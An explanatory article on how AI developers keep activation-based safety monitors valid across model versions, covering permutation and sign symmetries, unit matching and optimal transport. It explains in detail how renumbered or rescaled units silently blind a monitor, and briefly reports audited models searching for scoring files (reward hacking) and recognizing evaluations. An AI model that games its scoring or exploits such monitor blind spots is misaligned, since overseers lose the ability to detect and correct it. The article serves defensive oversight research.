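# Matching units and features across neural networks for safety audits: permutation symmetry and optimal transport

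## What a safety monitor reads, and why unit numbers are not fixed

A neural network computes its output through long lists of internal numbers, and AI developers have begun to use those numbers as warning signals. One number may rise when a user asks for help with a cyberattack, or when the model looks for a way to cheat on a task. A monitor is any fixed procedure that reads such numbers and raises an alarm. Each monitor fits one particular model, but developers keep training their models and regularly replace them. Each time, someone has to check whether the monitored number still represents what it did before.

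Matching methods try to find the counterpart, in a new model, of an internal number from an old one. They draw on permutation symmetry and optimal transport. Permutation symmetry means that a network's internal parts can be renumbered without changing what the network computes, so a part's number alone doesn't identify it. Optimal transport is the theory of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the least total cost, and it can be used to relate parts that have no clean one-to-one partners.

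### Units, directions and alarms

A network's internal numbers are arranged in layers. In the simplest kind of layer, each hidden neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs are the layer's activations. A unit is one numbered position in the layer's list of activations, such as neuron 17 of layer 5.

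Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its hundreds or thousands of entries also count as units. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually corresponds to a direction, which is a combination of units in fixed proportions, rather than to a single unit.

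The simplest way to read a direction is with a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes inside a live language model, describes a probe that detects toxic comments. Its pipeline feeds 2,000 online comments, half of which crowd workers judged toxic, to GPT-2, a small, older language model. It saves one residual-stream vector per comment, at the last token, and uses logistic regression to find the weights that best separate the toxic comments from the rest. On held-out comments, a toxic comment outscored a harmless one 82 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the layer. The pipeline then stores the weights along with the layer, the kind of vector and the token position, and reloads them as a guard that can stop GPT-2 mid-reply.

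Google runs probes of this general kind on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how they built probes to catch cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their plainest version averages over the n tokens of a prompt:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j at one fixed layer near the middle of the model, and w is the list of learned weights. The system adds a constant and maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold τ, the system can intervene. The team chose τ on separate validation data to keep a weighted combination of misses and false alarms low, with the most weight on false alarms for harmless traffic. The better probes combine the tokens in more sophisticated ways than a plain average, but they also produce a score and compare it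 with a threshold. Probes trained only on short prompts did badly on long ones, even though the model had not changed.

A linear probe needs labeled examples of whatever it is to detect. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

For any one token, nearly all the z's are zero. To label the fifth direction, for example, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which z₅ is high. After that, z₅ can trigger an alarm just as a probe's score can. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a routine in which the company's researchers find a transcript where a model behaves worryingly, pick out the important SAE features active in it, and reuse them as probes on other transcripts.

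### An audit before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published account of the model's abilities and safety tests, gives an example of this method. Anthropic trained an SAE on one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline then compared contrasting pairs of texts to find the features for a list of concepts chosen in advance, including deception, distress, awareness of being evaluated, and reward hacking (earning the reward without properly doing the task).

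During the later stages of training, the company periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript if that value fell in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the pipeline dropped clusters in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model merely reading a text about deception. People reviewed the worst of what remained. In one flagged episode, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored, which it found.

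Anthropic's alarm threshold is a percentile on a calibration set, so a developer who recalibrates it on a new model will keep getting a steady trickle of flagged transcripts, whatever the feature has come to represent. A steady alarm rate is therefore poor evidence that the monitor still works. Human review would expose the problem through false alarms, but it would not find the transcripts that the feature missed, because nobody reviews those.

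Reusing one dictionary on several versions of a model is already normal practice. For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), Anthropic trained an SAE on one checkpoint and applied it to others, after confirming that how accurately it rebuilt the activations and how few features it needed to do so both stayed stable. Anthropic then compared an early checkpoint with the final model and found that several features for fake or fictional content had become much more active on tests of misbehavior, which fitted other signs that the model had learned to spot such tests. But the two stability measures describe the dictionary as a whole, so a single feature could change its meaning without changing either measure much.

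Anthropic has since added another tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a description in words. An investigator model used it for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. All the activations came from an early checkpoint, so the findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the two are internally similar.

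### Swapping two units

Why should anyone doubt that unit 1 in the new model is unit 1 in the old? A network with two hidden units is enough to show it:

f(x) = 2·relu(x − 1) + 3·relu(−x)

In the network 2·relu(x − 1) + 3·relu(−x), unit 1 is relu(x − 1) and unit 2 is relu(−x). At x = 2 their activations are (1, 0), and the output is 2·1 + 3·0 = 2. If the two units swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network becomes 3·relu(−x) + 2·relu(x − 1). At x = 2 the activations are now (0, 1), and the output is still 2. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever unit 1 exceeds 0.5 would raise one at x = 2 before the swap but not after it.

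| Input | Units before the swap | Units after the swap | Output, before and after | Alarm before | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | yes | no |
| x = −1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | no | yes |

The monitor now misses the input it should catch and flags one it should ignore. Testing the network's outputs cannot reveal the change, because they are the same as before for every x.

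The units in a layer of any width can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that the layer passes on a sum over its units, which does not depend on their order. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the matrix form. A network without biases can be written as f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the same function to each entry. Let P be a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the output unchanged, because σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x) and the Pᵀ then cancels the P.

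A layer of n units has n! such orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states. The example above has 2, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800. If no two units in a layer are identical, Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) multiply the counts across layers in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*. Two hidden layers of ten units therefore allow about 13 trillion versions of one network. Robert Hecht-Nielsen characterized these permutations in 1990, and a follow-up he co-wrote, *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, worked out the algebraic group they form together with sign reversals.

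The entries of a transformer's residual stream can also be renumbered without changing what the model computes, but every layer reads from and writes to that stream, so all layers must use the same renumbering. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, randomly renumbered the entries in seven models (in some designs an entry may also change sign). The outputs changed by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. For four language models, Sweeney also listed the ten residual-stream entries that contributed most to an output, before and after the renumbering. The two lists had no entry numbers in common, but all ten matched once Sweeney translated the numbers back.

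Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream breaks a probe that reads it, just as renumbering units breaks a monitor on a single unit. A probe with weights (2, −1) gives the vector (3, 1) a score of 5, but reordering the vector to (1, 3) changes the score to −1. The note stored in the *Undercurrent* pipeline would not reveal the problem, because the layer, the kind of vector and the token position are all still correct. Reordering the weights to (−1, 2) restores the score of 5. Renumbering the hidden neurons inside a layer does not affect a residual-stream probe, because those neurons are numbered separately from the residual stream's coordinates. An SAE's features also have their own numbering.

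### What "still means the same" can mean

If someone has found a likely counterpart for the monitored feature, the claim that it "still means the same" could be a claim about inputs, namely that the feature is active on the same texts as before. Checking this by running both models on the same texts and comparing the activations takes fairly little compute. However, the result holds only for those texts, and a safety monitor tends to matter most on rare texts that a general collection may not contain.

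The claim could also be that the feature still has the same effect on the output. Activations alone cannot show this, so researchers use a causal test, in which they change the feature and check whether the output changes as predicted. Anthropic ran one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave. Without intervention, the model misbehaved in none of them. The researchers then suppressed directions related to recognizing a test, including the "fake or suspicious content" feature. The misbehavior rate rose for some directions, to at most 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random SAE features produced no misbehavior. A feature's effects can also change during training, and Anthropic reports that they often did in Mythos Preview.

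An alarm's old threshold can be wrong even when a feature still responds to the same inputs and has the same effect on the output. Renumbering is only one of the changes that preserve a network's function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these changes. With relu, one can also shrink a unit's incoming weights and bias and enlarge its outgoing weight to compensate. Suppose the first term of the example is rewritten as 20·relu(0.1x − 0.1). The unit is still active only for inputs above 1 and contributes the same amount to every output, but at x = 2 its activation is 0.1 instead of 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would now go off above x = 6 instead of above x = 1.5.

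The monitor's job determines which of these claims matters. Google's probe has to recognize harmful prompts, and it can do that whether or not the direction it reads influences Gemini's reply. Anthropic's argument that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognized tests is causal, so it would fail if the feature no longer affected behavior, even if the feature still activated reliably.

### Four kinds of new model

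The difficulty of the problem depends just as much on where the new model came from. Pure renumbering is the easy case because the two networks compute the same function and their units can be matched exactly. A developer with a record of the renumbering can correct the monitor perfectly. Deployed models are seldom renumbered by accident. Researchers use renumbering mainly to test matching methods, because they know the correct matching in advance.

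A fine-tuned descendant is made by training the old model's weights further, so its unit 17 starts out as the old unit 17. Sweeney finds that keeping the inherited numbers is a strong default for such models. The main worry is that a unit or feature has changed while keeping its number, rather than that units have traded places.

A separately trained model of the same design has the same number of layers and units, but it started from different random weights, so its unit 17 need not correspond to the old model's unit 17. It also computes a somewhat different function, so some units may lack the good counterpart that was guaranteed in the swap example. A model with a different architecture can also have a different number of units. For example, 896 residual stream entries cannot pair off completely with 1,536, and there may be no layer that clearly corresponds to the one the monitor was reading.

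Researchers have proposed three kinds of methods for matching units and features across networks. The most direct matches each unit in the old model to the single unit in the new model with the most similar weights or responses. Optimal transport can split an old unit's match across several new units, and some versions can leave a unit unmatched. Subspace methods compare the spaces spanned by whole sets of activations, on the assumption that features are directions and that the numbered axes have no special meaning.

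## The case for matching units one to one

Two networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data usually end up about equally accurate, although their weights look unrelated. People who match units one to one think much of this difference arises because the networks have learned much the same units but store them in a different order. If so, reordering one network's units to match the other's would reveal the units they share. A developer could then move a monitor from unit 17 of the old model to the unit that does the same job in the new one.

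Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to merge networks by averaging their weights. A successful merge is only weak evidence that the units were matched correctly. Averaging units with unrelated functions can be expected to make the merged network fail, but a merge can succeed even when many of the pairs are wrong.

### How the idea developed, 2015 to 2022

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. They correlated the activations of neurons in image classifiers over a fixed set of photographs. They tried pairing each neuron with exactly one neuron in the other network, predicting a neuron from a few neurons in the other network, and clustering the neurons of both networks into groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), simple edge detectors in the early layers recurred reliably,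 while more semantic representations sometimes differed. This result is unfavorable for safety monitoring because a concept like deception has much more in common with the semantic representations than with an edge detector.

In 2021 Rahim Entezari and three colleagues made a much bolder claim about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which adjusts a network's weights in many small steps to lower its loss, a measure of its errors. They conjectured that if networks are wide enough (have enough units per layer), the units in nearly all the solutions SGD finds can be renumbered so that the solutions lie in one basin. The loss would then never rise to a peak along the straight line between the weights of any two solutions.

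*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of this claim. The weak version requires only that each pair of networks has some renumbering of units that removes the ridge between them. For three networks A, B and C, these renumberings need not agree, so following a unit from A to B and then to C could lead to a different unit than matching A to C directly. The weak version is therefore not enough for a developer who carries a monitor through several releases.

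The first evidence was weak. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that Entezari's group proved the property for two-layer networks at initialization, before any training. For trained networks, they compared the ridges between separately trained networks with the ridges between randomly renumbered copies of a single network, and found no statistical difference. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) object in *Git Re-Basin* that the same result could appear if the separately trained networks differed in more than their numbering. Settling the question required finding the renumbering and showing that it removed the ridge. The 2021 search method took days and lowered the ridges only modestly. *Git Re-Basin* provided algorithms that ran in seconds or minutes.

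### Pairing units by their activations

Activation matching pairs units that respond alike. Both networks process the same inputs, and the method computes the correlation between every unit of network A and every unit of network B. The correlation is 1 if two units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. With d units in each layer, the result is a d × d matrix C. The method then looks for the pairing π that maximizes

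C(1, π(1)) + C(2, π(2)) + … + C(d, π(d))

where π(i) is the partner of unit i and no two units may share a partner. This is the linear assignment problem, and standard algorithms such as the Hungarian method solve it exactly in a reasonable time. Suppose each network has three units, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

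A greedy method takes the largest number first, which pairs A1 with B1. The largest number left is 0.6, for A3 and B3, which leaves A2 with B2. The total is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.7. The best assignment pairs A1 with its second-best match, B2, which leaves B1 for A2, and its total is 0.8 + 0.85 + 0.6 = 2.25. The other four possible assignments total at most 1.3.

Ainsworth and colleagues derive nearly the same method from least squares. They look for the reordering of B's units that brings B's activations closest to A's. This is an assignment problem that uses sums of products of activations in place of correlations. Both versions worked equally well in their tests. Each layer can be solved separately, and one pass over all or part of the training data provides all the activations.

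The example also shows that the best overall assignment may not pair a monitored unit with the unit most like it. B1 behaves most like A1, but the assignment moves a monitor on A1 to B2 because this maximizes the total over all units. Proponents of one-to-one matching can reply that B1 cannot be the counterpart of both A1 and A2, and that A2 has no other plausible partner. This reply assumes that every unit has exactly one counterpart. If B1 combines the jobs of A1 and A2, one-to-one matching cannot represent that. It also gives every unit a partner even when no good one exists, so the correlation is needed to judge whether a pairing is meaningful.

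A perfect correlation between two units doesn't guarantee that the same alarm threshold works for both. The rescaled unit in the previous section has a correlation of 1 with the original but needs a different threshold.

### Pairing units by their weights

Weight matching needs no inputs. It relies on the idea that two units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably do the same job. The two-unit network from the previous section, 2·relu(x − 1) + 3·relu(−x), shows how it works. Each unit has an incoming weight, a bias and an outgoing weight, which are (1, −1, 2) for unit 1 and (−1, 0, 3) for unit 2. Let network A be the original and network B the copy with the units swapped. To score a pair, multiply the corresponding numbers and add up the products:

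| | B1: (−1, 0, 3) | B2: (1, −1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, −1, 2) | 5 | 6 |
| A2: (−1, 0, 3) | 10 | 5 |

Keeping the numbering as it is scores 5 + 5 = 10, and undoing the swap scores 6 + 10 = 16, so weight matching finds the right answer.

Deeper networks are harder, because the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next. Let Wₗᴬ and Wₗᴮ be the weight matrices of layer l in the two networks, and let Pₗ be the matrix that reorders that layer's units in network B. Leaving out the biases, weight matching tries to maximize

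Σₗ ⟨Wₗᴬ, Pₗ Wₗᴮ Pₗ₋₁ᵀ⟩

where the angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The network's inputs and outputs keep their order, so the first and last P change nothing. The score for layer l depends on the order chosen for layer l − 1, and therefore the layers cannot be solved one at a time.

Ainsworth and colleagues get around this by changing one layer while holding the others fixed. The matrix Pₗ then appears in only two terms, one for the layer's incoming weights and one for its outgoing weights. Finding the best Pₗ becomes a linear assignment problem with the similarity matrix

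Wₗᴬ Pₗ₋₁ (Wₗᴮ)ᵀ + (Wₗ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ Pₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁ᴮ

The algorithm starts from the existing numbering, solves this problem for each layer in random order, and repeats until a full pass changes no layer. It must stop because every change raises the total and there are only finitely many ways to number the units.

The algorithm stops at a pairing that no reordering of a single layer can improve, but this may not be the best pairing, because reordering two layers together might improve it. With more than one hidden layer, finding the best pairing is NP-hard, and *Git Re-Basin* proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to it, assuming P ≠ NP. Merging two ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, gave 51 percent accuracy when the algorithm ran until it stopped, but only about 7 percent after a single pass.

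In the handful of cases Ainsworth's team tried, the algorithm exactly recovered a random renumbering of a network's units in three or four passes. It took 3 seconds on a network with three layers of 512 units and 33 seconds on a ResNet-50. Weight matching is attractive for safety work because it doesn't require examples of the rare behavior a monitor is meant to catch. But it doesn't prioritize the weights that matter on the inputs the model actually receives. Ainsworth's team expected this to be a handicap and were surprised at how little it affected merging.

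### The merging test

The usual test of a pairing is the loss barrier. Let Θ_A be all the weights of network A, Θ_B the weights of network B after matching, and L the loss. The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between the two networks, minus the average loss at its ends:

barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) − ½(L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B))

If both networks have a loss of 0.2 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.9, the barrier is 0.7. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero.

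Averaging two networks that compute the same function can change that function if their units are numbered differently. In the two-unit network, averaging the original and the swapped copy without matching gives both units an incoming weight of (1 − 1)/2 = 0 and a bias of (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. Each unit then outputs relu(−0.5) = 0 for every input, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Undoing the swap before averaging gives the original network.

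Ainsworth and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Matching completely removed the barrier between separately trained models, first for simple networks that recognize handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and then for ResNet-20 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. No one had previously shown a zero barrier between separately trained ResNets, a widely used family of image classifiers. This is the best evidence that networks differ largely in how their units are numbered.

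The result depended on width. A barrier remained at the standard width of ResNet-20 and reached zero only in versions with 32 times as many units per layer. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier by 67 percent. Matching also failed early in training and at some learning rates. *Git Re-Basin* suggests that the algorithms may have missed a suitable renumbering for the narrow networks, or that these networks may differ in some way that renumbering cannot undo. Nobody can check every renumbering, since a ResNet-50 has about 10^55109 of them.

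*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that the numbering of units separates perfect solutions in one simple class of networks, linear networks with invertible weight matrices and no relu or similar function between layers. The perfect solutions of such a network fall into separate pieces, with no continuous path of perfect solutions between them. The pieces differ in the sign of a determinant, a number computed from a matrix. An invertible matrix never has a determinant of zero, so the sign cannot change along such a path. Swapping two units reverses the sign, so with suitable renumbering, a path connects any two perfect solutions through other perfect solutions. The path may be curved, so this is a weaker property than a zero barrier.

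*Git Re-Basin* also contains a counterexample, which is more instructive for monitoring than its role in the paper suggests. The task is to recognize points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, for which x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Two networks with two hidden layers of two units each solve it perfectly, and multiplying out their weights gives these units:

| | Network A | Network B |
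|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 − x₁ and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and 1 + x₂ |
| Second hidden layer | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) | relu(x₁) and relu(−x₂) |

Network A tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B does the reverse. There are four ways to renumber the units, and the loss barrier between the networks remains under all of them. Ainsworth's team conclude from this that the single basin results from SGD training, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

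Yet the second hidden layers of A and B are identical. A monitor built on relu(x₁) in that layer of A would work unchanged in B, even though no renumbering lets the two networks merge. B already has relu(x₁) in its first layer, while A has it only in the second. So a high barrier does not show that a particular unit lacks a counterpart, and a search restricted to the same layer can miss a counterpart in another layer.

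### Merging without correct pairs

For an auditor, the more dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong pair because the merged network works. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, showed how easily that could happen. They trained pairs of very wide image classifiers separately and averaged their weights without any matching. The merged networks were almost as accurate as the originals:

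| Network and dataset | Accuracy lost without matching | Accuracy lost with weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.5 points | none |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The figures show that these networks can merge without matching. They don't show that matching does harm, because they are averages over three merges and vary a good deal. Accuracy also stayed high when the researchers renumbered the units at random before merging.

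Ito and colleagues traced this to how few units the wide networks really use. In the layers they examined, most positions carried almost no signal, and the active positions in one network rarely coincided with the active ones in the other. The weights of one network also nearly ignored the activations of the other. When the two are averaged, each therefore goes on computing in its own part of the merged network at reduced strength. At layer l, the merged output is roughly

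(½)ˡ × (output of A + output of B)

The merged network behaves like an ensemble of A and B. It keeps both sets of units, and averaging does not require a unit of A to do the same job as the unit of B in the same position.

This does not invalidate the *Git Re-Basin* result. Ito's team needed stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and with weak weight decay the unmatched networks had large barriers. Because the signal shrinks with every layer, the team also had to rescale the merged network's outputs before its loss came close to that of the originals. In Ainsworth's own experiments, unmatched networks merged badly and matched ones well, so matching did help there. But the two studies used the same architecture, dataset and 32-fold widening, and a near-zero barrier appeared in one with matching and in the other without it. The barrier alone is therefore not enough to tell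 which of the two explanations applies.

In *Mode Combinability*, Csiszárik, Kiss and colleagues (2023) matched two wide image classifiers by their weights, then tested the pairs by breaking some of them. In one layer at a time, they ranked the pairs of filters (the image-network counterpart of units) by how strongly their activations correlated, and randomly re-paired the lowest-ranked ones so that no filter kept its partner. In most layers, breaking up to half the pairs did only mild damage to the merged network. In four layers, the merged network still performed well with every pair broken.

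In those four layers, a pairing would have passed the merging test even though the experimenters had deliberately replaced every match. Csiszárik and colleagues suggest that many filter weights are close to zero, so mixing in the wrong partner adds only a little noise. They also speculate that the filters most important to the network correlate more strongly across models and are easier to match. If so, the one-to-one view may hold for a core of important units even though it fails for the rest, and a safety monitor could depend on either kind.

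The same experiments offer the view some support. When the team aligned two models to a third, the two also merged well with each other, although nobody had matched them directly. We would expect this if the three models shared a common numbering of their units. But the aligned models still labeled a substantial fraction of the test images differently, so they were far from being renumbered copies of one network.

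The difference between merging and monitoring is even greater for rare inputs, because the loss is an average over many inputs. If a unit responds to one input in ten thousand, pairing it with the wrong partner may hardly change that average, but it could ruin a monitor built to catch those inputs. Ainsworth's team asks whether merging causes networks to forget rare examples.

### Giving units fixed identities

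Matching would be unnecessary if a given feature always ended up on the same unit. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues call this property neuron identifiability in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026). In an ordinary network, the random starting weights determine which unit learns which feature. Some designs try to prevent this by making the units different from the start. For example, they may fix some of each unit's weights at values that training cannot change, so that swapping two units changes the network's function.

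Bürgin and colleagues show that this is often not enough. Suppose one unit doesn't receive a certain pixel as input. If neighboring pixels nearly always have similar values, the unit can use them in its place and learn the same feature as a unit that receives every pixel. The two units are then interchangeable on the data, even though their inputs differ. This depends on whether one unit would need much larger weights to compute the other's feature, because training tends to favor small weights.

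To test this, the team trained pairs of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the total correlation of three kinds of pairing: the best one found by activation matching, the existing numbering, and random pairings. When the fixed weights were large, the existing numbering did almost as well as the best pairing and much better than random ones. When the fixed weights were all zero, the design still ruled out exact swaps, but unmatched networks merged poorly, and matching helped about as much as in ordinary networks.

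The drop in accuracy from merging without matching also depended on the data. In an experiment with artificial data and large fixed weights, accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied in 2 directions, 15.7 points with 8 directions, and 6.1 points with 32. Units had more opportunities to substitute for one another when the data was simpler.

A developer could in principle build a model with large fixed weights so that a monitor made for a unit in one network also works on the unit with the same number in another. Such weights also limit which features the network can learn easily, and developers have to accept that limit before training. The findings also matter for ordinary models. If units are nearly interchangeable on the available data, several pairings may score almost equally well, and chance may decide which scores highest. Comparing the best pairing with the existing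 numbering and with random pairings, as Bürgin's team did, gives some indication of how meaningful its score is.

### Why signs matter in transformers

The work on merging looked only for reorderings, but in many current language models an entry of the residual stream can change its sign as well as its position. Sweeney proves that the possible changes depend on how the model normalizes the residual stream, that is, rescales it before passing it to a layer.

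Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and many others use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, a measure of the entries' overall size. Both usually go on to multiply each entry by a learned number, the gain. Leaving the gains aside, take the vector (3, 1) and reverse the sign of its second entry:

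| Vector | After RMSNorm | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1.34, 0.45) | (1, −1) |
| (3, −1) | (1.34, −0.45) | (1, −1) |
| (−3, −1) | (−1.34, −0.45) | (−1, 1) |

With RMSNorm, reversing the sign of one input entry reverses the sign of the same output entry and leaves the others unchanged. The weights that read and write that entry can then change sign to compensate, so the model computes exactly what it did before. With LayerNorm, reversing one entry changes the average that LayerNorm subtracts from every entry, which loses information the weights can't recover. Sign reversal therefore works with LayerNorm only when it is applied to all the entries together.

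Sweeney's theorem states this in general. A LayerNorm model allows any reordering of the residual stream, with or without a sign reversal of the whole vector. An RMSNorm model allows any signed permutation, which is a reordering with a separate choice of sign for every entry. For d entries there are d! reorderings and 2ᵈ × d! signed permutations, so three entries have 6 reorderings and 48 signed permutations. If the gains distinguish the entries, the model allows no rotations that mix them, unless someone first folds the gains into the neighboring weights. Sweeney tested the theorem's limits by reversing individual signs in GPT-2 and adjusting the other weights as if it used RMSNorm. The outputs changed by as much as 105.8, whereas permitted changes cause only rounding error.

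A linear probe's weights also have to change sign when the entries they multiply do. If the second entry of (3, 1) reverses its sign, the previous section's probe with weights (2, −1) gives a score of 7 instead of 5, and changing the weights to (2, 1) corrects it. Real probes spread their weight over hundreds or thousands of entries. If about half of those entries have reversed and the weights stay the same, the probe measures a direction almost perpendicular to the right one.

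Ordinary activation matching fails on such models, because a unit and its sign-reversed counterpart have a strongly negative correlation. Suppose that unit B1 in the earlier example has its sign reversed. The first column of the table changes sign:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | −0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The correct pairing, A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, now scores only 0.8 − 0.85 + 0.6 = 0.55. The method instead selects A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, which scores 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 but gets two of the three pairs wrong. Matching on absolute values and checking the signs afterwards fixes this. The correct pairing then scores 2.25 again, and the −0.85 between A2 and B1 shows that B1 needs its sign reversed.

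Sweeney proves that if the entries are uncorrelated with one another and at least two have reversed signs, then even with unlimited data, signed matching pairs every unreversed entry correctly and every reversed entry wrongly. If each sign is random, it gets about half of the pairs right. Sweeney also applied a recorded signed permutation to language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to recover it from activations. Signed matching found 49.4 to 49.9 percent of the correct pairs, close to the predicted half. Absolute matching recovered every pair and every sign from the same activations. For such exact copies, it needed between 22 and 500 tokens of text, depending on the model.

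Absolute correlation is the right choice for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, but not for relu neurons. The sign of a relu neuron cannot be flipped, because relu(−x) is not the negative of relu(x). The neurons relu(x) and relu(−x) respond to opposite inputs and are negatively correlated, so matching by absolute correlation could pair a neuron with one that detects the opposite.

Another of Sweeney's experiments measured what happens to a working component when someone moves it with or without the signs. The component was a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specializes a model for one task, in this case judging whether a film review is positive or negative. Sweeney trained an adapter on each of two models, applied a recorded signed permutation to the models, and moved the adapters across in different ways:

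| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Renumbered model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter moved unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs included | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter with every weight in the right place but the wrong signs was no better than no adapter. This is less surprising given how much wrong signs add to the squared error. A weight with the wrong sign is off by twice its size, so its squared error is four times its square. If half the signs are wrong, the total squared error is about twice the squared size of the adapter, whereas leaving the adapter out gives an error of only once that amount.

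One can transfer a sparse autoencoder in the same way, by applying the signed permutation to the weights that read the residual stream and those that write back to it. Every feature then has exactly the same activation as before, so its number and alarm threshold remain valid. Under these conditions, the case for one-to-one matching is nearly proved, because the counterpart exists, absolute matching finds it, and the monitor's reading does not change.

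The conditions are strict, however. In the recovery and adapter tests, the two models computed the same function, and Sweeney had a record of the correct answer. A complete set of pairs and signs is not evidence that these conditions hold. When Sweeney shuffled the activation data so that no real correspondence remained, about 50 percent of the fitted pairs still had negative signs, as they would in a true random signed permutation. When two models were trained separately in the normal way, only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the entries kept the same partner across different kinds of text.

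## The case for optimal transport between units

Supporters of optimal transport doubt that units in separately trained networks pair off exclusively, as one-to-one matching assumes. One network may have more units than the other, or use three units for a job that the other does with one. Some units may have no counterpart, either because only one network learned what they detect or because they carry mostly noise. In these cases, forcing every unit into an exclusive pair creates false matches.

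Li and colleagues found in 2015 that for many units, but not all, the most similar unit in the other network was also the partner in the best one-to-one assignment. They suggested that two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same subspace.

### Fusing networks of different widths

Singh and Jaggi (2019), in *Model Fusion via Optimal Transport*, merged two trained networks into one. They argued that correspondences between units are more likely to be soft than exact, especially when the layers differ in size. For each layer in order, their algorithm measures the distance between every unit of network A and every unit of network B, using either their incoming weights or their activations on a few hundred inputs. It then finds the way to transport A's units to B's that minimizes the total distance moved. For each B unit, it takes a weighted average of the A units transported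 there and averages the result with the B unit's own weights. It uses the same assignment to rearrange the incoming weights of A's next layer.

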